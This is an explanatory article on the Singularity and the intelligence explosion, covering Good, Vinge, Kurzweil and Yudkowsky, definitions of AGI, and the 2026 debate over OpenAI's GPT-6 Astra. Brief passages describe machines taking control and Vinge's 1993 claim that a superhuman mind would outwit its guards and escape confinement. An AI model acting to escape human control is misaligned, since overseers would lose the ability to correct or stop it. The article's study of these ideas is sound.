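# The Singularity and the intelligence explosion: what the terms mean and how they relate to the scaling of deep learning

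## The idea in outline and its first statements

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about what would happen once artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work of making better AI. Each system would help build a successor that was better still at that work, and AI would improve much faster than it does while people do the research. Writers disagree about how fast this improvement has to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets no particular speed but requires AI progress to accelerate even if computing power and the number of human researchers both stop growing. Chan and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton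 and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, do not think an explosion has begun. AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, but they judge that productivity gains are still below the threshold for an explosion, though probably approaching it. "The Singularity" is an older and looser name for this claim and several others.

### Basic terms

The AI systems in question are neural networks. A *neural network* is a large mathematical function built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. These numbers make up most of the network's *parameters*, and the largest networks have many billions of parameters. In *training*, a computer sets the parameters by running the network on many examples or tasks and, after each batch, adjusting the parameters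 slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. The result is a *model*. *Running* a model, which researchers also call inference, means applying it to new input, such as a question or a half-written program, while keeping the parameters fixed. Deep learning means building AI in this way, using networks with many layers. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but once training is over the owner can run many copies of the model at the same time.

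*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train models, run them, and do the experiments that test new ideas before a large training run. A better method can reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this improvement, and it doubles when the same ability takes half as much compute. For someone with a fixed number of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency has about the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

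*AI research and development* (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI systems. Chan and colleagues divide its results into hardware and software advances. Hardware advances give researchers more or better computing equipment, and usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Software advances improve the data, the algorithms, the code and the way a laboratory organises its work. A company can use a better model for the next round of software research almost immediately, which is why most current discussion of an intelligence explosion concerns software.

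The last of the basic terms is mathematical. A quantity A grows *exponentially* when its rate of growth is proportional to its size:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here A₀ is the starting value and k is a constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. Exponential growth has a fixed *doubling time* of about 0.69 divided by k, whatever the size of the quantity. Tadepalli cites measurements by the research organisation METR in which the "time horizon" of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. The time horizon is roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Over three years, doubling every four months gives a 512-fold increase, but doubling every seven months gives only about a 35-fold increase. Both are exponential,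 because each doubling takes as long as the one before. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time tends to get shorter.

### Turing and von Neumann

The expectation that machines would overtake people is as old as the electronic computer, but early statements of it differ on what would drive the process. In Turing (1951), *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, the driver is hardly technical. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave this lecture on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. Each guest speaker faced replies from a panel that regularly included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

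Near the end of his talk, Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences of building them. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views on intelligent machines, reproduces the passage, in which he remarked that the machines would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another. He concluded that people would sooner or later have to expect the machines "to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which an imaginary people have destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted. Turing also mentioned a more immediate worry, intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs. The machines in this passage improve by surviving and talking to one another, but none of them designs another. Turing therefore forecast machine superiority without the feedback that defines an intelligence explosion.

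The word "singularity" has a separate origin. After the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for fellow mathematicians. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance, he wrote, of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The metaphor would have come easily to either man, and Ulam does not make clear which of them used it.

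That sentence is weak evidence for the claim, common in later writing, that von Neumann foresaw the Singularity. It is a recollection of one undated talk and does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann did think about machines that make machines. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts that in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he described a minimum level of complexity that automata would need before they could evolve by natural selection. Ulam mentions the work on automata elsewhere in the memoir but does not connect it to the remark. Vernor Vinge, whose *The Coming Technological Singularity* gave "Singularity" a narrower meaning, also thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

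### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, combined the idea of machines that surpass people with the idea of machines that design machines. His best-known statement of this is from the mid-1960s, but in his own notes he traced the point to a book review he published in 1951.

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to train to tell shapes apart. Near the end of the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people could have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected machines to take over the problems of science and technology. The result might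 be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near some critical size, in which case the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

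Four years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route. He wrote that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. A note to the essay defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that had yet occurred in any science, without specifying a growth curve.

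The paper that later writers quote is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The paper appeared in a volume of *Advances in Computers* with a 1965 copyright date, though some catalogues list it as Good (1966). The paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to Gizmodo, people who quote the paper almost always leave this sentence out.

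Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument has had many critics. The explosion depends on repetition, with a first system building a second and the second building a third. Ord notes that the passage only implies this repetition. Good came closer to stating it in his introduction, where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

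Good went on to call the first such machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition; the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it. In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aims. Here he relies on the machine to explain how its makers can control it, which is strange because it assumes they already have a fair amount of control.

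Good put a half-playful value on the ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good proposed a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. All three texts reflect the belief that human ability spans a narrow range and that machines would not stay in it for long,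 though Good offered little evidence for this.

### The machine Good expected

Much of Good's 1965 paper discusses how an ultraintelligent machine might remember, recall and understand, though it does not give a detailed design. Good estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, which work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and that people were likely to build it with a very large artificial neural network. An ordinary electronic computer attached to the network would do the work that could be reduced to formal rules.

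Good based his account of how the network works on the ideas of Donald Hebb, the Canadian psychologist who wrote *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a large group of neurons that become active together and briefly act as a unit. In Good's version, an assembly stays active for about half a second and suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex during that time. A word or familiar phrase often corresponds to one assembly. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller, more densely connected groups that typically stay active for ten seconds after the assembly has broken up. Two assemblies are associated when they share subassemblies, and the subassemblies still active from recent words help bring the next word to mind.

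On this theory, learning is a change in the strength of connections. Good suggested giving each artificial connection a limited set of possible strengths. A connection that had just helped to switch a neuron on or off would have a small chance of moving up one step, and one that had been idle for some time would have a small chance of moving down. The chances were small because strengths that changed with every use would shift too quickly for the machine to be useful. The instructor would teach by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. Good expected a network to pick up the meanings of words this way, so that its builders would not first have to solve the problems of semantics. He wanted the machine to be good at language partly so that a person could teach it quickly and it could later teach the person.

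In outline, Good's design resembles the systems of the 2020s. It is a very large network whose connection strengths hold what it has learned, with command of language near the centre of the design. The engineering is different. Good thought that tiny short-range radio transmitters might connect the neurons, with each linked pair tuned to nearly the same frequency. His chance steps up and down also differ greatly from modern training, in which a computer calculates how each parameter should move. Still, a brain-like network that learns from experience was part of the idea from the start, before deep learning began to work.

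### The forecast

Good made three dated predictions. In the 1958 lecture he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1988. This assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In the 1965 paper he was more cautious about the date but predicted a more capable machine, writing that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

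They did not, and the forecast failed. No machine has met his definition since. It requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, an OpenAI model of 2026, still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete. In the 1962 essay, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines limited by it, he wrote, would still be enormously useful for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought a ceiling was unlikely.

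The failure suggests that Good underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, and it is a reason to be cautious about anyone else's confident dates. It does not test his other claim, that an explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine were built, because no such machine was built in the twentieth century. His conclusion combines the two claims in one sentence, but either could be wrong while the other is right.

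## What "the Singularity" has meant

By the 2000s people were using "the Singularity" for several claims about the future, often without saying which one they meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI, sorted the main ones into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He called the schools Event Horizon, Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a bolder one.

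The event horizon, or prediction horizon, is the claim that people cannot predict what will happen once there are minds smarter than theirs. Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole improves faster and faster, along curves regular enough to extrapolate. The intelligence explosion is Good's claim about machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky was not neutral, since he listed himself beside Good as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, but his division broadly fits what the leading authors wrote.

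### The prediction horizon

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word its modern use. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To keep the world intelligible in a story set more than a century ahead, he said, a writer needed a nuclear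 war in between.

Ten years later Vinge set out the argument at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. The essay circulates under two titles, *The Coming Technological Singularity* and a shorter one. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
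- Large computer networks "wake up", together with their users, as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge suspected that using computers to improve people, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

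Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up progress for the same reason that human minds once did. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, where every change has to be tried out in the real world. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from people as people are from animals, and they might well create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge's essay therefore includes an intelligence explosion, but he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it people would have only a glut of technical riches.

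Because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, Vinge believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he still thought the range reasonable. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that range remain.

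The hardware argument was less certain than the steady curve suggests, because nobody knew how much computing power a brain has. Vinge reported a debate on this at a workshop in 1992. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

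This school's bolder claim is that the future after superhuman minds is completely unpredictable. Vinge gave this as his reason for the name, saying in a remark preserved by Elon University that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. That is true of single moves, but even a weak player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. A person can therefore know a good deal about the result without knowing what a superior mind will do. Vinge himself departed from the strict claim in his 1993 essay, where he predicted that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined because a mind thinking a million times faster than its guards would find a way out.

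Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be wrong about the Singularity if hardware performance began to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was that engineers might have all the hardware they needed but be unable to write software that organised it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-serious law for such a world, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds only the same fixed amount to what the software can do.

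Vinge therefore advised people to watch progress on large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel computers. The second trend has supported his forecast, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks that engineers train on thousands of chips at once. If 2030 passes without a superhuman mind, his forecast will have been wrong, but that would not refute his core claim that such minds are possible and would make the future different in kind, because that claim has no deadline.

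### Accelerating change

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues from the history of technology in general. He says that people expect the future to change about as fast as the recent past did, and that this "intuitive linear" view is wrong because technological change is exponential. His law has three parts. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one takes over and growth continues.

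The essay's best evidence concerns computers. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He counted the shrinking of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law, as the fifth method to drive this growth, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected the shrinking to end by 2019 and the growth of computing to continue without it.

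Kurzweil then extended his argument from computers to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thought was doubling about every ten years. He concluded that people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in only 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. These figures are correct if the rate doubles all at once at the start of each decade. Ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly, the first 25 years produce about 67 years of progress and the century produces about 15,000. A much bigger problem is that people can't measure a "year of progress" across medicine, transport and everything else as they can measure computing speed per dollar.

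Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, whose definition is reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes it as a period in which the speed and impact of technological change will transform human life irreversibly. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, the book predicts that AI will reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers will essentially merge around 2045.

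Kurzweil's dates have not moved much in twenty years. He published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still attributes both dates to him. He forecasts that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, or one every eight months starting in 2025. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to know what would count as a doubling.

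Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the technological Singularity, does not expect a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite. His 2001 essay describes the Singularity as a nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where growth looks infinite to people today but remains finite. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, recounted by Ord, Kurzweil preferred a model of doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, to models in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He said "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

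The core claim of this school would be wrong if change slowed down for a long time across many technologies. A stall in one technology would not refute it, since the law allows for methods that run out. The law is therefore difficult to refute in any one decade, because its defenders can say that the next method is on its way. Kurzweil's bolder claim, that the curves are smooth enough to date particular inventions, is easier to test. If no AI can do everything that a person can by the end of 2029, he will have been wrong about the date that matters most. A correct forecast would be impressive but would not prove the claim, since a forecast can come true for reasons other than the curve behind it.

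### The intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky's core claim is broader than Good's. It covers any technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest people now alive, including devices that connect a brain to a computer. People with such devices could use their extra intelligence to design better ones, which would make them better designers still. The claim is only that this feedback exists, whatever its strength.

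The bolder claim is that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, like a nuclear chain reaction. This requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 1.1 others, a single improvement leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth round alone. If each leads to 0.9 others, the chain ends after about ten improvements in total. Yudkowsky expected a self-sustaining chain to run at the speed of electronics rather than of human neurons, and to produce superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best humans, before it reached physical limits. He did not expect it to follow a smooth curve.

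The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* entry, like Tadepalli's definition, does not specify a speed. The feedback continues until it reaches some limit far above human intelligence, either quickly, in a "hard takeoff", or slowly, in a "soft takeoff". In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but could barely plan for a hard one. A change that took a century would satisfy the wiki's definition but not that of Chan and colleagues, which requires years of advances within months.

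The bolder claim would be doubtful if AI systems did most AI research but progress was no faster than before. It would also be wrong if progress sped up for a while and then stopped well short of superintelligence. The core claim is harder to refute, because that would require evidence that smarter minds are no better than ordinary ones at making minds smarter still. That seems unlikely, which is why most serious disagreement is about how strong the feedback is rather than whether it exists.

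### Where the claims conflict

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the three bolder claims tend to contradict one another, while the three core claims support one another. If technology is accelerating, superhuman minds will arrive sooner. Once they exist, they can improve their own design, and the world they make will be strange to people.

The bolder claims fit together much less well. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Nobody can make this forecast if the future beyond superhuman minds is unpredictable, and the forecast is too low if those minds set off an explosion, because progress will then run faster than a curve that human engineers produced. Kurzweil's dates raise the same problem. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, so most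 of the growth he predicts falls in years when, on the other two views, his curve should no longer hold.

He wrote in 2001 that some people would say nobody can see past this horizon, but that human beings have enough power of abstraction "to make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". He admitted that he had found it hard to look beyond this point when he wrote his first book in the 1980s. His argument counters the strict claim that nothing at all is predictable. It gives much less support to numerical predictions such as "a billionfold by 2045", because a general ability to reason about the future does not supply a precise quantity or a date.

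Vinge also extrapolated from a hardware curve, but he avoided the contradiction by using the curve only to estimate when the horizon would arrive. His view conflicts even less with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Someone can consistently believe that minds will become vastly more capable and that nobody knows what they will do. The two views conflict only if nothing beyond the horizon can be predicted, not even that the minds there will be superintelligent.

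### Other meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), a conference paper that later became a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified nine meanings of the term in the literature. He agreed that the three largest groups were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited this grouping to a 1998 work, published nine years before Yudkowsky's essay. He also noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses the word in several ways.

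Some of the other meanings are parts of these three. One is simply the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever process. Another is technology that helps people develop new technology faster, with no mention of AI. Others are quite separate:

- A *phase transition* is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a civilisation of artificial minds in place of a human one. Sandberg compares it with the evolution of many-celled animals from single cells.
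- A *complexity disaster* is a crisis in a world that has become more productive and less stable as its parts have become more connected.
- An *inflexion point* is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- *Infinite progress* means that some quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg found that few people, if any, think this plausible.

The inflexion point is almost the reverse of what most people mean. Sandberg describes it with the equation for growth towards a ceiling:

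dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here X is the amount of knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r sets how fast knowledge grows. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows towards zero. Anyone who used the word in this sense would be predicting that the acceleration is about to end. Yudkowsky did not count this as a school of thought, because it is a definition with no argument attached.

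Of the term's meanings, infinite progress has probably caused the most confusion. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume that some quantity must become infinite, and then to dismiss the subject as physically impossible. Researchers have fitted several of the growth models to real data to estimate when a singularity would occur. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, called the usefulness of these fits debatable.

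### Three invented histories

Three made-up histories of 2026 to 2046 show how much the main meanings differ. Each uses an index of how cheaply machines can do a fixed set of tasks.

In the *steady* history, the index doubles every year for twenty years and ends about a million times higher. Human engineers do the research, with AI as a tool. Machines do an enormous amount of routine work at almost no cost, but no machine has greater general intelligence than a person.

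In the *burst* history, the index doubles every year until 2030, when AI systems take over the research on AI. The supply of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The next six doublings take eight, six, four, three, two and one months, so the index rises 64-fold in two years, compared with fourfold at the old pace. Then the systems run out of improvements to find, and the index hardly rises after that. The systems are as good as the best people at AI research and worse than people at many other things.

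In the *slow* history, the index rises each year by a tenth of its 2026 value, so by 2046 it has only tripled. Researchers still learn, one piece at a time, how to build a general mind. In 2044 they finish a machine that is better than the best people in every field. It starts work on a successor but progresses no faster than its makers did.

| Meaning | Steady | Burst | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon | No: no superhuman mind | No: no superhuman mind | Yes, from 2044 |
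| Accelerating change | Yes | No: the curve bends sharply in 2030 and goes flat in 2032 | No: the gain is the same every year |
| Intelligence explosion | No: people do the research | Yes, on some definitions | No: the new machine does not speed up research |

Each history is a singularity in only one of the three senses, and even then with a qualification. In the steady history, Kurzweil would be right about acceleration but wrong about 2045, because nobody's intelligence has grown a billionfold. In the slow history, the superhuman mind Vinge predicted would arrive fourteen years after the end of his window, and the faster progress he expected would not follow. Sandberg's survey includes a simple model like the slow history, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly until it passes the human level. People may still be surprised when it does, because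 they notice differences near their own level far more than differences far below it.

The choice of definition matters most for the burst history. Its last three doublings fit three years of progress at the old pace into six months, which matches the description by Chan and colleagues. Progress also accelerates with chips and people fixed, as Tadepalli requires. The history does not match Yudkowsky's bolder claim, because no superintelligence appears. The burst ends at an inflexion point, so someone who used "Singularity" to mean an inflexion point could call 2032 the Singularity too.

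### How people use the word now

People have never kept these meanings apart in everyday usage. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in which the Singularity is a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. In 2011 a *New Yorker* writer used the term for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as human intelligence, and attributed this meaning to Kurzweil. But Kurzweil puts that moment in 2029, sixteen years before his Singularity.

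In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He borrowed "event horizon" from one school and "takeoff" from another. The sentence is hard to accept in Vinge's sense, because somebody past the horizon should find the world unintelligible, and Altman describes one in which robots do not yet walk the streets and people still die of disease. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, a claim that people on social media hotly debated. In physics, nothing that crosses an event horizon can come back, so Altman could also have meant that the process was no longer reversible. That claim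 would need different evidence from the other two.

Comments by Altman and Elon Musk brought the word back into the news in July 2026. Fortune called it a term once associated mostly with science fiction, and quoted Altman as saying that for the first time in more than ten years he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. OpenAI had not announced a superintelligence at the time.

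## How AGI and superintelligence differ from an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability. AGI is roughly human performance across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is far beyond the best humans. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up as a result. In most senses, "the Singularity" is an event, such as the arrival of the first superhuman mind, or its consequences, such as a future that people cannot predict.

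AGI, an intelligence explosion and the Singularity each need a different kind of evidence. Examiners could in principle find out whether a system is an AGI by testing it for a few weeks. Such tests would not show whether an intelligence explosion was under way, because researchers would need measurements from at least three dates to show that the rate of progress had risen. They would also have to show that AI's own work caused the rise, rather than extra money or chips. For the Singularity in Vinge's sense, they would have to ask whether people could still make sense of the world.

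People often link these terms in a sequence in which engineers build an AGI, the AGI sets off an intelligence explosion, the explosion produces superintelligence, and the world changes beyond recognition. Events might happen in that order, but each step is a separate prediction.

### What the definitions of AGI count

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition therefore depends partly on the economy. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If AI made routine programming almost free, programming would make up a smaller share of the value of all work. A system that could do little else would then be further from meeting the definition, even though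 its abilities had not changed.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans this meant and what the systems would be smarter at. Depending on the answers, the phrase could describe anything from the equivalent of a slightly better-than-average office worker to a superintelligence.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that they separated depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can perform). Their levels of depth run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A chess program can be superhuman at one task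 and useless at the rest. A system that is superhuman across the board is a superintelligence, so on this scale AGI and superintelligence differ only in degree. A system's place on the scale does not depend on how quickly it reached it or on who built it.

The most detailed definition comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. To count as AGI, a system must be at least equal to a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have drawn from more than a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. A total of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

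| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

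Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could keep learning from experience as a new employee does. A model with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% and still not be an AGI, even if companies used it for much of their work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation.

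*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits this approach with using psychological theory to fix the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favoured model lacks. The paper also criticises the definition for leaving out the ability to act autonomously and for not making clear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. A system could therefore reach 100% and still fail the charter's test because it needed constant supervision.

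### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These differences became a public argument when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he added that it was "sort of" here.

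Brockman does not seem to have been applying the charter. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted him as expecting AI that could handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Computer use is one of Astra's strengths, but the charter's test is harder to pass. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests AI on business tasks with many steps, according to OpenAI results reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That looks low for a system that outperforms people at most paid work, although a human result would make the score easier to interpret.

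The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This standard measures learning rather than work or existing knowledge. The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra did on its latest test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level.

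Astra's score depended heavily on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. ARC Prize found that with this second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

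So Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people do, but ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The definition covers any skill a person can acquire, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn. ARC Prize also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called success on the games "great and impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but denied that it proved AGI. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, he thought Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

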